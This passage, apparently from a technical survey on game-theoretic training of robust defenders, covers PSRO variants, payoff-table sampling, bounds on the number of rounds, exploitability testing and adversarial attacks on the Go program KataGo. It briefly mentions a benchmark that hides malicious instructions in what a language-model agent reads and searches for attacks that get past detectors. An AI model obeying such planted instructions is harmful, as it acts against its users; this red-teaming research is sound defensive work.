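The first term is the largest amount by which the table understates the payoff of a possible alternative, and the second is the amount by which it overstates the payoff of the current mixture. An error in the column of attack j is weighted by y_j, so it can't affect the defender's gain if the attacker never plays j. A matching bound holds for the attacker, with errors weighted by x.

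If the defender has n_D policies and uses s_D of them, and the attacker has n_A attacks and uses s_A, the number of entries that matter is

n_D · s_A + n_A · s_D − s_D · s_A.

For a 20 by 20 table in which each player mixes four strategies, this is 144 of the 400 entries. A defender who only wants the floor needs just 80 entries, the scores of its four active policies against all 20 attacks.

### Regret-Weighted Payoff Sampling

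The operator doesn't know in advance which strategies the equilibrium will use. Lanier and colleagues' method, Regret-Weighted Payoff Sampling (RWPS), estimates this as it goes along. It simulates the entries that seem most important and predicts the rest:

1. Describe each policy by a list of numbers, for example the average and spread of its outputs in 32 fixed test situations.
2. Train three small networks to predict the payoffs of a pair from the two descriptions, using every entry simulated so far, including those from earlier rounds.
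3. Solve the game 32 times, each time with a random subset of the strategies and with predictions varied according to their uncertainty. Average the resulting mixtures, and shift them a quarter of the way towards equal probabilities.
4. Score each missing entry by multiplying the two strategies' average probabilities by the disagreement between the three networks.
5. Simulate the entry with the highest score, or, 15% of the time, a random one.

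The shift towards equal probabilities lets RWPS test strategies that all 32 solutions ignored. The random choices protect against missing a dangerous attack because it resembles a weak one. Two attacks may behave identically in the 32 test situations but very differently elsewhere. If the method has tested one thoroughly and found it weak, but has never simulated the other, the networks predict that the untested attack is weak too. A fixed rule that uses only the descriptions and past results would make the same choices whether the untested attack was harmless or dangerous. For any such rule, Lanier and colleagues construct a game in which the rule never simulates the dangerous attack.

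Random choices made little difference to the results in Lanier and colleagues' ordinary test games, so they are mainly a safeguard. The same paper also describes a procedure that doesn't need them. It simulates every policy against the attacks in the current mixture and every attack against the policies in the current mixture, solves the game again, and repeats until no relevant entry is missing. This takes at most n_D + n_A repetitions and never requires more simulation than filling the whole table. The procedure suits a defender better because it tests every known attack against every policy that the operator might deploy.

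### A certificate from simulated entries

The sharper bound contains the errors e_ij, which are known only in tests. Lanier and colleagues therefore derived a certificate that uses only simulated entries. It requires simulating every active policy against every active attack. When calculating what a player could gain by switching, it gives each missing entry the best possible payoff for that player, so a missing entry can't hide a profitable switch. It then adds a margin for noise in the simulated entries and for any solver error. RWPS uses earlier results to choose which entries to simulate. An ordinary Hoeffding margin doesn't allow for this, so the certificate uses a slightly wider one.

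The certificate was correct in all 48 test runs, but it was too loose to be useful. It allowed gains of 0.52 to 0.94 of the payoff range, whereas the true figures averaged between 0.02 and 0.06. The main reason was that Lanier and colleagues simulated only four episodes per entry. For a game with 80 relevant entries and a noise level of 0.1, they calculated what better certificates would cost:

| Certified gain from switching | Episodes per relevant entry | Total episodes |
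|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 16 | 1,280 |
| 0.10 | 101 | 8,080 |
| 0.05 | 408 | 32,640 |

Lanier and colleagues report that their sharper bounds are four to six times tighter than 2τ. They made this comparison with the version of the bounds that needs the true payoffs, so an operator can't expect the same improvement from the certificate.

### How RWPS performed

Lanier and colleagues first used artificial games with 21 strategies per player, small enough to calculate the true exploitability. In one, each strategy has a hidden quality, and a simple product of these qualities determines the payoffs. Another is a version of Colonel Blotto, where each player distributes five soldiers over three fields. Each population grew from 3 to 14 strategies, and the methods could simulate 5% of the table in each round. Exploitability here is the larger of the two players' gains, as a fraction of the payoff range,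 so their sum could be up to twice as high.

| Method | Episodes | Hidden qualities | Colonel Blotto |
|---|---|---|---|
| RWPS | 256 | 0.024 | 0.082 |
| Minimum-regret-first search | 256 | 0.091 | 0.222 |
| Random entries, one constant for the rest | 256 | 0.113 | 0.293 |
| Every entry simulated | 784 | 0.036 | 0.045 |

Minimum-regret-first search, an older method, takes the pair of strategies with the smallest known gain from switching and tests another possible switch. RWPS clearly beat it on both games. About 62% of RWPS's advantage over random sampling came from its predictions, and the rest came from its choice of entries.

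On the first game, RWPS did about as well as the full table while using a third as many episodes. That game suits RWPS unusually well because the equilibrium uses only two strategies per player, so only 80 of the 441 entries matter, and the payoffs have exactly the form that the method's simplest prediction model assumes. In Colonel Blotto, where each player mixes 12 strategies and 360 entries matter, the full table did significantly better.

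Lanier and colleagues also ran a more realistic test on CyGym, a simulator in which an attacker tries to take over computers on a network. They began with 25 known entries of a 6 by 6 table and let each method simulate some of the other 11. RWPS reached its lowest exploitability after simulating one entry, while random sampling and minimum-regret-first search needed most of the 11. A version of RWPS that kept the predictions but chose entries at random did almost as well, so most of the benefit on CyGym came from the predictions. The reference table used to measure exploitability was estimated from only 16 episodes per entry, so small differences between methods are unreliable.

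The choice of which payoff table entries to simulate mattered more in a new game about prompt injection against language-model agents. On a third network simulator, Cyberwheel, the noise was larger than the differences between entries, and all the methods that simulated entries did about equally well.

### Simulation-Free PSRO

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Simulation-Free PSRO*, stop running separate simulations for the table. They identify these simulations as PSRO's main computational burden and give an example with four players, ten policies per player and 1,000 episodes per entry. Adding the tenth policy for each player takes 3.4 million episodes, compared with about 10,000 to train one response. Most of this imbalance comes from having four players. With two players, the same step adds 19 entries and takes 19,000 episodes, about as many as training the two responses. Each player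 needs around 100 policies before the simulations for a step take ten times as many episodes as the training.

Liu and colleagues reuse the training episodes to estimate payoffs, since the new response already plays against the old policies in them. One version of their method, taken from anytime PSRO, shifts the opponent's mixture during training toward policies that have recently done well against the new response. They also limit each player to a window of 30 policies so that there are enough training episodes for each opponent.

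When the window is full, the method has to delete a policy. To choose one, it finds an equilibrium of what Liu and colleagues call a "sketchy" payoff table, which records average results from training. It sets aside the policies the equilibrium uses and repeats this with the remaining policies until none are left. It then deletes the policy with the lowest probability in the last group. Ranking policies by their average result would work less well, because a policy that loses to most opponents may still be the only one that beats a strong opponent.

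Results recorded during training are inaccurate estimates of the finished response's payoff because the response keeps changing. If its success rate against an old policy rises steadily from 20% to 80%, the recorded average is 50%, although the finished response succeeds 80% of the time.

Liu and colleagues tested the method on Leduc poker and five-card Goofspiel, a bidding game. In the two-player games, it had the lowest exploitability of the methods compared, though in Leduc poker it was only slightly ahead of a PSRO variant that rewards new policies for behaving differently from old ones. Standard PSRO took 2.58 times as long as the method in Leduc poker, 1.81 times in two-player Goofspiel and 6.23 times with three players. In Leduc poker, removing the limit on the window or deleting policies at random made the results clearly worse.

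These exploitability figures are hard to achieve in practice. Liu and colleagues calculated them for the equilibrium mixture of each method's final policies, and Simulation-Free PSRO can't compute that mixture without an accurate table. An operator who used the rough table instead might deploy a more exploitable mixture. The 2τ bound doesn't help, because the errors in the recorded results have no known limit.

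The proof that the loop ends at an equilibrium also no longer applies, because the method deletes policies. Liu and colleagues offer a convergence proof for an idealised version that deletes only policies with zero probability. Their measure of progress is the sum of the players' payoffs, but that sum is constant in a zero-sum game, so the proof doesn't show that the loop stops.

An operator could recover the 2τ bound by simulating every entry in the final window's table to within τ. For 30 policies and 30 attacks, with τ = 0.02 and 95% confidence, this would take about 11.8 million episodes, compared with 161 million for a table of all the policies and attacks from 100 rounds. The bound would cover only the attacks still in the window, so the operator should also test the final mixture against the deleted ones.

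## How many rounds the loop needs and how to need fewer

Every round of PSRO takes two training runs and a new row and column of simulations, so the number of rounds largely determines the total compute. Zhang and Sandholm showed that this number can grow exponentially, even with exact best responses, in games that take only a few lines to describe.

### Guessing a string

Suppose a defender chooses a secret string of k binary digits, one digit at a time, while an attacker tries to guess it. The defender scores 100 if the guess is wrong and 0 if it is right. A simulator for this game needs only a few states per digit, because it just tracks whether the guess has been right so far. But the number of possible strings doubles with every digit, so 20 digits give 1,048,576.

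In the only equilibrium, both players choose all strings equally often. A round adds at most one string per player, so finding the exact equilibrium takes over a million rounds. An approximate equilibrium takes far fewer. When both lists contain the same t strings, the defender picks one uniformly at random and the attacker guesses it with probability 1/t. The floor is then 100 − 100/t, and the ceiling is 100 because the defender could switch to an unlisted string. The loop needs about two rounds to get a new string onto both lists, so reaching a gap of 1 point takes about 200 rounds, however long the strings are. In general, reaching a gap of ε, as a fraction of the score range, takes about 2/ε rounds.

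Intermediate rounds give poor mixtures. When the defender has just added a string that the attacker's list lacks, the restricted solution uses that string every time. An attacker who guesses that string reduces the floor to 0. This is another reason to keep the mixture with the highest recorded floor instead of the latest one.

### Climbing one number at a time

Zhang and Sandholm's bigger-number game has a much simpler equilibrium. Both players pick a number from 0 to n − 1. If the numbers are equal, neither player scores. Otherwise the player with the bigger number wins 1 point from the other, or 2 points if the numbers differ by exactly 1. The only equilibrium is for both players to pick n − 1.

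Suppose n = 5 and both lists start with only 0. The best reply to 0 is 1, which wins 2 points, while 2, 3 and 4 win only 1 point each. Once both lists contain 0 and 1, both players always pick 1, so the best reply is 2, and so on.

| Round | Listed numbers | Both players pick | Best reply | Floor | Ceiling | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −2 | 2 | 4 |
| 2 | 0, 1 | 1 | 2 | −2 | 2 | 4 |
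| 3 | 0 to 2 | 2 | 3 | −2 | 2 | 4 |
| 4 | 0 to 3 | 3 | 4 | −2 | 2 | 4 |
| 5 | 0 to 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The gap stays at its maximum until the last round, so accepting an approximate equilibrium doesn't reduce the number of rounds here, and the gap can't be used to measure the loop's progress.

If the players spell out their numbers in binary without seeing each other's digits, 20 digits again give over a million strategies. Starting from random numbers helps little, because the larger of two is on average two thirds of the way up the range, which still leaves about 350,000 rounds. Tie-breaking can't speed this up, because the best reply to any mixture of listed numbers is at most one above the largest of them.

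Zhang and Sandholm's other results depend more on how the algorithm breaks ties:

| Game | What players see | Assumptions about the algorithm | Rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| String guessing | Everything | None | Exponential, but only for an exact equilibrium |
| Bigger number | Not each other's digits | Random start | Exponential even for a large gap |
| Bigger number, every win worth 1 | Everything | Random start, worst choice among tied best responses | Exponential even for a large gap |
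| k situations, each with its own choice | Everything | Worst start and worst choice in every tie | Exponential for a gap below 2/k |

When every win is worth 1, all numbers above the opponent's are equally good replies. An oracle that always returns the largest finishes almost immediately, and one that chooses among them at random needs tens of rounds. Only an oracle that always returns the smallest has to go through all the numbers.

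The game in the last row is a tree, in which only one path leads to each situation. Chance picks one of k situations. In one of them the players play matching pennies, and in the others the attacker can win only if the defender makes a mistake. Against a defender who makes no mistakes, the attacker's choices in those other situations don't matter, so 2^(k−1) attacks tie as best responses. If ties are broken in the worst way, the loop adds these attacks one after another. Adding a response only if it improves the player's score by some minimum amount prevents this. That rule doesn't help in the other three games, and Zhang and Sandholm left open whether it guarantees a reasonable number of rounds in every zero-sum tree game.

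### Rounds in practice

Actual runs are usually far shorter. Zhang and Sandholm report that variants of the algorithm needed only tens or hundreds of rounds to play well in games far too large to enumerate, citing the board game Barrage Stratego and the video game StarCraft as successes. Playing well doesn't prove low exploitability, since nobody can compute an exact best response in such games. But the laser tag experiments described earlier, where exact best responses were available, took only 14 to 47 rounds.

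The loop can't finish until it has found at least as many strategies as the equilibrium mixes. Dinh, Yang and colleagues proved in *Online Double Oracle* (2021) that if the equilibrium is unique, both players mix the same number of strategies, so neither mixes more than the player with fewer options has available. If the sensor can stand in only 32 positions, for example, the robot needs to mix at most 32 paths, however many the map allows. When both players have many options, this limit is too high to help. In random symmetric games, the equilibrium uses about half of all strategies on average, so double oracle saves little work.

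### Mixing at every decision point

Mixing complete policies can be wasteful. Suppose an attacker chooses one of two rooms, the defender sees which one, and they play rock-paper-scissors there. A pure strategy for the defender fixes a move for each room, so there are 3 × 3 = 9 of them. McAleer, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *XDO*, ran double oracle on this game 150 times from random starts, and it added all nine in 122 runs. With ten rooms there would be 59,049 pure strategies, although the defender only has to choose among three moves in each room.

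*An Exact Double-Oracle Algorithm for Zero-Sum Extensive-Form Games with Imperfect Information* (Bošanský, Kiekintveld and colleagues, 2014) had already addressed this problem by listing sequences of actions instead of complete strategies. If the listed sequences leave a player with no listed continuation, the algorithm fills in a default action. It then adds the sequences that make up the best responses, and it always ends at an exact equilibrium after finitely many rounds. In border patrol and a version of tic-tac-toe with hidden moves, where few sequences are active at equilibrium, it was faster in every test than solving a linear program for the full game. In simplified poker it wasn't always faster, but it needed less memory.

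Extensive-form double oracle (XDO) builds its restricted game from single actions. At each decision point, defined by everything the player has seen and done so far, the restricted game allows every action that some policy in the population would take there. The solver can therefore combine one policy's move in the first room with another's in the second, even if no policy in the population makes both moves.

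The number of rounds is at most the number of decision points of both players, counting the ends of the game. A best response that uses only allowed actions can't beat the restricted solution by more than the solver's tolerance. So in every round except the last, at least one best response takes a new action, which adds at least one new decision point to the restricted game. In practice, a best response often adds useful actions in many places at once. On Leduc poker, XDO was less exploitable after 7 rounds than PSRO was after 150.

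This bound can still be enormous because it counts histories. In the bigger-number game with 20 binary digits, each player has about a million decision points. If the observations are real numbers, such as a robot's joint angles, there are infinitely many decision points and the bound gives no limit.

XDO also moves computation from the outer loop into solving the restricted game, which is much harder than solving a payoff table. McAleer and colleagues solved it to a tolerance that began at 0.35 and shrank by 2% per round. Tang, Dinh and colleagues (2023), in *Regret-Minimizing Double Oracle for Extensive-Form Games*, showed that because the tolerance shrinks exponentially, the total number of samples can grow exponentially with the number of decision points. Their alternative, Periodic Double Oracle, needs only polynomially many samples. *Sample-Efficient Regret-Minimizing Double Oracle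 in Extensive-Form Games* (2024) adapts how often the restricted game expands, which gives a bound polynomial in that game's final size.

NXDO, the version of XDO for neural networks, lets the solver choose a policy from the population at every step, and that policy then chooses the action. This also works with continuous actions. NXDO beat PSRO on a version of Leduc poker with 20 copies of each action, but by a smaller margin than XDO did with exact best responses, because solving the restricted game took so many episodes.

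### Learning the mixture gradually

Online Double Oracle replaces the exact solution of the restricted game with small updates. Let ℓ_i be the loss of listed policy i against the opponent's current mixture, on a scale from 0 to 1. The player multiplies the policy's probability by

e^(−μ · ℓ_i),

where μ is a step size, and then rescales all the probabilities to add up to 1. This rule is called multiplicative weights. After every update, the player looks for the best response to the opponent's average play since the list last changed. If the response is new, it joins the list and all probabilities become equal again.

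Regret is the player's loss minus the loss of the best single policy in hindsight. Dinh and colleagues proved that after T updates, the average regret is at most

√(k ln k / (2T)),

where k is the final length of the list. This holds whatever the opponent does, so the player also learns to exploit a weak opponent, which an equilibrium mixture doesn't do. If both players use the method, their average mixtures approach an equilibrium, with a gap of at most the sum of their average regrets.

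With 20 policies on each list, a guaranteed gap of 0.02 takes about 300,000 updates. Each update includes a best-response search, so the guarantee is useful only if the oracle is very fast. Even then, ordinary multiplicative weights on a complete list of n policies has the bound √(ln n / (2T)), which is lower unless n exceeds about 10²⁶. The number of possible neural policies is larger than that, but finding a best response among them is slow. In the worst case, the list also grows until it contains every strategy.

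This method is hard to use after deployment to learn from real attacks, because the update needs the loss of every listed policy and an operator normally sees only the loss of the one that ran.

### Choosing the least exploitable mixture

The anytime double oracle algorithm chooses a player's mixture against an opponent who can use every strategy, which prevents the gap from rising. In the bigger-number game with n = 5, the gap falls from 4 to 2.67, 2.22 and 2.08 before it reaches 0. The mixtures in the middle rounds are much better, but the loop still takes five rounds.

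The same example shows why the oracle has to return new strategies. When 0 and 1 are on the lists, the least exploitable mixture is 0 with probability 2/3 and 1 with probability 1/3. Against this mixture, 1 and 2 are both best replies, each with an average score of 4/3. If the oracle returns 1, which is already listed, the gap stays at 2.67. McAleer and colleagues therefore require a best response that isn't in the population yet, if one exists. They warn that such a response may be hard to find with reinforcement learning.

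For neural policies, Anytime PSRO approximates the least exploitable mixture by training an attack and adjusting the defender's mixture at the same time:

1. Start with equal probabilities for the defender's policies and a new attack network.
2. Train the attack for a few steps against the current mixture.
3. Shift probability towards the policies that do best against this attack.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times, and then add the attack to the attacker's population.

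The algorithm does the same with the roles reversed. In the deep-learning experiments, it adjusted the mixture every ten training iterations, using the results of recent episodes. It doesn't need a payoff table, so it avoids the simulations discussed in the previous section.

The gap could rise by at most 2ε per round if the algorithm computed an exact best response before each adjustment and brought each player's mixture within ε of the least exploitable one. Anytime PSRO has no such guarantee because its attack may lag behind the changing mixture, which then shifts towards policies that beat a half-trained attack.

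In the 2022 experiments, Anytime PSRO did better than PSRO on 13-card Goofspiel and about as well on Leduc poker, where its exploitability curve was much smoother. The difference was clearest in a game with continuous actions, where two players push a point up or down a hilly surface. PSRO's mixtures were more exploitable than its random starting policies for about 5 million episodes, while Anytime PSRO's exploitability rarely increased.

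### Adding a policy that already mixes

All the methods so far add best responses, which are normally deterministic, so the population needs many policies if the equilibrium mixes many actions. *Self-Play PSRO* (McAleer, Wang and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with rock-paper-scissors extended to six moves in a circle, where each move beats one neighbour and loses to the other. Three pure strategies are enough in this game, because playing every other move equally often is an equilibrium, although the paper states that all six must be added. With an odd number of moves, all of them are needed. A single policy that chooses evenly among all the moves would solve the game in one step.

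Self-Play PSRO tries to find a policy of this kind. As in Anytime PSRO, an attack trains against the defender's mixture. At the same time, a new defender policy, which is part of that mixture, trains against the attack. At the end of the round, the algorithm averages the new policy over its training and adds the average to the population, along with the usual best response. To average neural network policies, it records the new policy's actions during the round and trains another network to imitate them. The new policy learns from episodes that the algorithm collects anyway, so it needs extra computation but no extra simulation.

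The method lowered exploitability much faster than Anytime PSRO in the first rounds of Liar's Dice, a small version of Battleship and repeated rock-paper-scissors. Later it tended to level off at a higher exploitability, because the mixture is harder to adjust while one of its members keeps changing. McAleer and colleagues therefore switched to Anytime PSRO after some rounds, but they have no principled way to choose when. They also can't guarantee that the averaged policy is near an equilibrium.

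### Why the payoff table is not enough

PSRO usually computes its meta-strategy from the payoff table of the current population. Junyu Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) proved in *Global Policy-Space Response Oracles for Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* that every rule of this kind does badly on some games. For any such rule, any starting strategy and any N, there is a symmetric game with N strategies in which PSRO with exact best responses either never reaches an equilibrium or reaches one only after adding every strategy.

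The proof constructs the game while the loop runs:

1. The rule computes a mixture from the payoffs of the listed strategies. It ignores all other strategies, so their payoffs are still open.
2. The proof then invents a strategy that beats every listed one and is the best response to this mixture, but would not have been a best response to any earlier mixture.
3. The loop adds this strategy, and the process repeats until there are N strategies.

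The last strategy beats all the others, so playing it every time is the equilibrium, and the loop couldn't have found it any earlier. Step 2 requires solving a set of linear inequalities, which always has a solution if the listed strategies exploit the current mixture less than they exploit any earlier one. Otherwise the loop may get back a strategy it already has, and if this continues forever, it never reaches an equilibrium. That can't happen if the loop always plays the restricted equilibrium, since no listed strategy exploits it. Under this rule, the loop always has to add all N strategies.

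The rule for choosing mixtures is what makes the loop slow, because a better-informed rule can solve the same kind of game quickly. Zhang and colleagues constructed games with 100 strategies in which a given rule needs 99 rounds, while a rule that uses all the payoffs needs three. If the equilibrium mixes S strategies, the second rule needs at most S + 2 rounds. Nobody could use it on a large game, where most payoffs are unknown, but it shows that information from outside the table can save many rounds.

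### Global PSRO

Zhang and colleagues judge a population by its population exploitability, the lowest exploitability that any mixture of its policies can achieve against opponents who can use any strategy. They average the two players' gains, so their figures are half the gap between the ceiling and the floor. In the bigger-number game with 0 and 1 listed, for example, the population exploitability is 1.33, half of the 2.67 that the anytime algorithm achieves.

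Global PSRO trains several candidate policies in each round and keeps the one that would improve the population most. In the 4 by 4 game, suppose the defender has D2 and D3, and the candidates are D1 and D4. The best mixture of D2 and D3 has a floor of 53.3. Adding D1 raises the floor to 60, while adding D4 leaves it unchanged, so Global PSRO keeps D1.

A round has two phases. In the exploration phase, the algorithm trains one network to respond to the restricted equilibrium and to 15 random mixtures of the population. The network receives the mixture as an extra input, so this produces 16 candidates with about as much simulation as one ordinary training run.

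To choose among the candidates, it estimates how exploitable the population would be after adding each one. It uses the method from Anytime PSRO, again with one shared network instead of 16 separate opponents. It then adds the candidate with the lowest estimate and the opponent it trained to test the enlarged population, so each round adds two policies.

The estimates can be misleading because a candidate looks good if the opponent that tested it was weak. Zhang and colleagues correct for this by also running that opponent against the old population's best mixture. If that opponent does less damage there than the one that tested the old population, the algorithm adds the shortfall to the candidate's score as a penalty. The penalty is largest when the new policy has a low probability in the enlarged mixture, since the improvement then can't be due to the policy itself.

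With exact best responses, Global PSRO reaches an equilibrium in finitely many rounds if the restricted equilibrium is always among the mixtures and wins all ties. Zhang and colleagues also proved a bound for some of the games that defeat table-based rules. With K mixtures per round, the expected number of added policies is at most

2 + 2S / (1 − (1 − c)^(K−1)),

where c is the smallest chance that one random mixture leads to a given missing equilibrium strategy. With K = 16 and S = 1, the bound is about 4.5 if c is 0.1 and about 16 if c is 0.01. In a real game, c is unknown and may be tiny. The bound doesn't cover all games either. In the bigger-number game, Global PSRO can climb at most two numbers per round, because it too adds only best responses to mixtures.

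### Results on 13-card Goofspiel

The largest test was Goofspiel with 13 cards. Zhang and colleagues gave each method the same number of simulator steps, enough for about 64 training runs of 2.4 million steps, and averaged the results over four repetitions. NeuPL also stores the population in one network. AlphaRank is a meta-strategy that weights policies according to a model of evolution.

| Method | 19.2 million steps | 38.4 million | 76.8 million | 153.6 million |
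|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global PSRO | 0.305 | 0.160 | 0.056 | 0.046 |
| PSRO with restricted equilibrium | 0.579 | 0.411 | 0.284 | 0.193 |
| PSRO with equal probabilities | 0.500 | 0.369 | 0.277 | 0.230 |
| Anytime PSRO | 0.404 | 0.223 | 0.223 | 0.191 |
| NeuPL with AlphaRank | 0.244 | 0.212 | 0.169 | 0.132 |

After a quarter of the steps, Global PSRO already had lower population exploitability than PSRO and Anytime PSRO did at the end. Its final result, 0.046, was about a quarter of theirs. The advantage seems to come mainly from how it selects candidates, since NeuPL shares a network between policies in a similar way but didn't do as well. In tests on smaller games, choosing a candidate at random, or training only against the restricted equilibrium, removed much of the benefit.

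All the figures in the table are estimates, because calculating population exploitability exactly would take too much computation for this game. Zhang and colleagues instead trained opponents extensively, and the true values may be higher. Global PSRO selects policies with a smaller version of the same procedure, so the estimates might favour populations whose weaknesses this kind of training tends to miss. Global PSRO also did best on Liar's Dice and Leduc poker, where exact calculation is practical, so this bias is less likely to explain the whole difference. On Kuhn poker, the smallest game, PSRO with the restricted equilibrium was about as good and sometimes slightly better.

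### Which meta-strategy to use

If the best-response oracle is exact and fast, the restricted equilibrium is the natural choice, because it takes little computation and the loop is certain to finish. The operator should ignore new responses that don't improve the score.

When each response takes hours of training, few operators can wait for the loop to finish. The least exploitable mixture is then a better target for attack training, because the operator would also deploy it if the run stopped then. Anytime PSRO is the simplest way to approximate this mixture. Self-Play PSRO may help in the first few rounds if good play requires a lot of randomness.

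Global PSRO has the strongest results when simulator steps are the main constraint and there are enough of them for many training runs. NeuPL was still ahead on Goofspiel after only eight runs' worth of steps. Zhang and colleagues tested Global PSRO only on card and dice games, so an operator defending a robot against false sensor readings should first compare Global PSRO with Anytime PSRO on a small version of the task.

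Giving every policy equal probability is worth considering if the payoff table is too noisy to trust, since this rule doesn't use the table. On Goofspiel it ended at 0.230, slightly worse than the restricted equilibrium at 0.193. Projected replicator dynamics, a rule from Lanctot and colleagues that adjusts the mixture gradually and always gives every policy some probability, ended at 0.366.

Mixing at every decision point suits tasks with a limited number of discrete decisions, many of which need randomness. A network defender who chooses among a few responses to each alert might benefit from XDO. For a walking robot with continuous readings, XDO's bound on the number of rounds is meaningless, and NXDO would have to solve a difficult game in every round.

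## Measuring exploitability and deciding when to stop

PSRO can stop simply because training missed a better response, so the operator needs a separate test before deploying the mixture.

### What a successful or failed attack proves

Suppose an operator claims that a mixture succeeds in at least 58% of episodes, whatever the attacker does. A single attack from the threat set refutes the claim if it holds the mixture to 45% over enough episodes to rule out chance. If a hundred attacks all leave the mixture above 58%, the claim may still be false, because the search may have missed an attack that brings it below 58%.

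For a mixture x with floor F, every attack a that a tester finds satisfies

F ≤ u(x, a).

A learned attacker therefore gives a lower bound on the defender's worst-case loss. Trying more attackers can only raise that bound. The gap between the bound and the loss from the best possible attack is the shortfall d₂ from the section on learned best responses, and testing alone gives no upper bound on it.

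*AutoDojo* (2026), a benchmark that hides malicious instructions in the material a language-model agent reads, relies on this asymmetry to report results without repeated runs, on the grounds that one success already shows what a realistic attacker can do. If a developer trains a detector on its attacks, AutoDojo searches again for attacks that get past the new detector. Likewise, an operator who changes the mixture after a test has to repeat the test.

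### Exact best responses in small games

In a small game, a computer can find the true best attack by fixing the defender's mixture and working backwards from the end of the game. At each of the attacker's decisions, it weights each possibility for what the attacker can't see, such as the opponent's cards, by its probability, then picks the action with the highest expected payoff. This requires going through every way the game could unfold. Bighashdel and colleagues measured exploitability this way in Kuhn and Leduc poker.

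*Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues, 2020) illustrates how computing an exact best response becomes infeasible as games get larger. The calculation takes 30 microseconds for Leduc poker and is barely feasible for two-player limit Texas hold'em, which has about 10¹⁴ decision points. It is infeasible for the no-limit version, which has about 10¹⁶⁰, and for Go, which has about 10¹⁷⁰. A robot with continuous sensor readings has infinitely many decision points.

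### Attackers that combine learning with search

For larger games, Timbers and colleagues train an attacker that also looks ahead. Before each move, it simulates many continuations, using the fixed opponent's policy to predict the replies. If the opponent holds hidden cards, the attacker samples possible hands according to how likely each is given the opponent's past actions. A neural network proposes moves and estimates who is winning. Training adjusts the network to match the search results and the outcomes of finished games.

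Approximate best response was compared with exact exploitability values where those were available. In Texas hold'em, local best response was also run, an older method that looks only a short way ahead and uses a poker-specific rule to judge positions.

| Game | Policy under attack | Share of true exploitability found by approximate best response | By local best response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liar's Dice | Random | 94% | – |
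| Liar's Dice | Trained with a standard RL method | 97% | – |
| Leduc poker | Random | 86% | – |
| Leduc poker | Trained with a standard RL method | 93% | – |
| Texas hold'em | Always folds | 100% | 99.7% |
| Texas hold'em | Random | 98.9% | 64.6% |
| Texas hold'em | Always calls | 69% | 99.1% |

The last row is the most useful for a tester. A policy that always calls ignores everything its opponent does, yet the learned attacker missed almost a third of what it could have won. Local best response did well there because its rule assumes an opponent who always calls. The learned attacker did better than local best response against the random policy. A tester who ran both methods and kept the more damaging result would have found at least 98% of the exploitability in all three hold'em cases.

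A strong opponent that isn't trained to exploit a policy is a poor test of how exploitable that policy is. In Leduc poker, a near-equilibrium player won only about 30% of what a best response could have won from the trained policy, because an equilibrium strategy isn't designed to exploit a particular opponent's mistakes.

Timbers and colleagues also attacked chess and Go programs they had trained in the style of AlphaZero, DeepMind's self-play system. In chess, the attacker beat a version saved after 50,000 training steps but failed against every version from 100,000 steps on. Those later versions could still be beaten, since even the fully trained program couldn't beat the chess engine Stockfish above level 5, and its network without search couldn't beat level 0. Timbers and colleagues think the attacker failed because it never won a game at the start and so had nothing to learn from. In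 Go, the attacker found a winning strategy however much search the program used, but took longer to find it when the program searched more.

This generality requires a lot of computation. In Leduc poker, the learned attacker took 150 seconds, five million times as long as the exact calculation. Each large-game experiment used 68 of Google's TPU chips for a day.

### Larger-budget estimates in 2026

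Recent PSRO papers mostly test with longer versions of their own training runs. In their simulations with moving agents, Bighashdel and colleagues used three test runs per player, which took 300,000 episodes, compared with 2.5 million over the 50 rounds of standard PSRO. That is thorough compared with a single round but small compared with the whole search, and three more runs could easily fail to find an attack that 50 rounds of training missed.

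Zhang and colleagues estimated population exploitability for Global PSRO on 13-card Goofspiel, but their estimates can err in both directions. A weak opponent makes the estimate too low, and a badly adjusted mixture makes it too high. Converted to ceiling minus floor, their published average rose from 0.112 after 76.8 million simulator steps to 0.168 after 96 million, although the true value can't rise as the population grows. If both averages cover the same four runs, the errors in the two estimates must add up to at least 0.056, which is more than half the final estimate of 0.092.

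The same check takes no extra work in other experiments. Whenever theory rules out a rise in a quantity, the measurement error is at least as large as any measured rise.

### The attack on KataGo

Go provides the best-documented case of a very strong policy with a large hidden weakness. KataGo, an open-source program, plays far better than any human. It combines a neural network with a tree search, and the number of "visits" measures how much it searches before each move. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Tony Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained attackers against a frozen copy of KataGo. The attackers could only place stones or pass, like any player. During training they could query KataGo's network on any position, but they had no access to its weights.

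A new attacker loses every game against KataGo, the same problem Timbers and colleagues had in chess. Wang and colleagues avoided it by training the attacker first against early, weak versions of KataGo and switching to a stronger one whenever the attacker won often enough. They then increased KataGo's search in the same way.

The first attacker won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search, after training with 0.13% of the compute used to train KataGo. It got KataGo to pass too early, while the attacker was ahead under the scoring rules in use. Wang and colleagues then added a rule against such passes, and the attacker lost all 1,000 games it played. An operator who retested only with that attacker would have concluded that the problem was solved.

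Running the same attack method again on the patched program produced a completely different attack. The new attacker leads KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then captures the ring. KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning typically stays above 99% until shortly before the capture. Training the new attacker took 2,223 GPU-days, about 14% as much as training KataGo.

| KataGo's search | Games | Attacker's win rate |
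|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 visits | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million visits | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million visits | 50 | 72% |

If both players take black equally often, a perfect player wins at least half its games against any opponent. With 4,096 visits per move, KataGo already plays well above the level of the best humans, but its worst-case win rate is at least 47 percentage points below the best possible. With 10 million visits, it takes more than an hour per move on good consumer hardware and still loses most games against the adversary.

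The attacker loses to amateurs. But a Go expert on the team learned the ring attack from the attacker's game records and beat a top-ranked KataGo bot in over 90% of games without computer help. Years of self-play had not exposed this weakness in KataGo.

### Three defences

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three ways to fix this in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*. The first came from KataGo's developers, who from December 2022 started 0.08% of its self-play games, and later a few tenths of a percent, from hand-written ring positions. The second was nine rounds of attack and retraining. For the third, Tseng and colleagues trained a new Go program with a vision transformer instead of a convolutional network like KataGo's, in case the convolutional network was the cause.

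| Defence | Attacker | Visits | Attacker's win rate | Attacker's compute, as a share of the defender's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ring positions, December 2023 | New "gift" attack | 512 | 91% | 6% |
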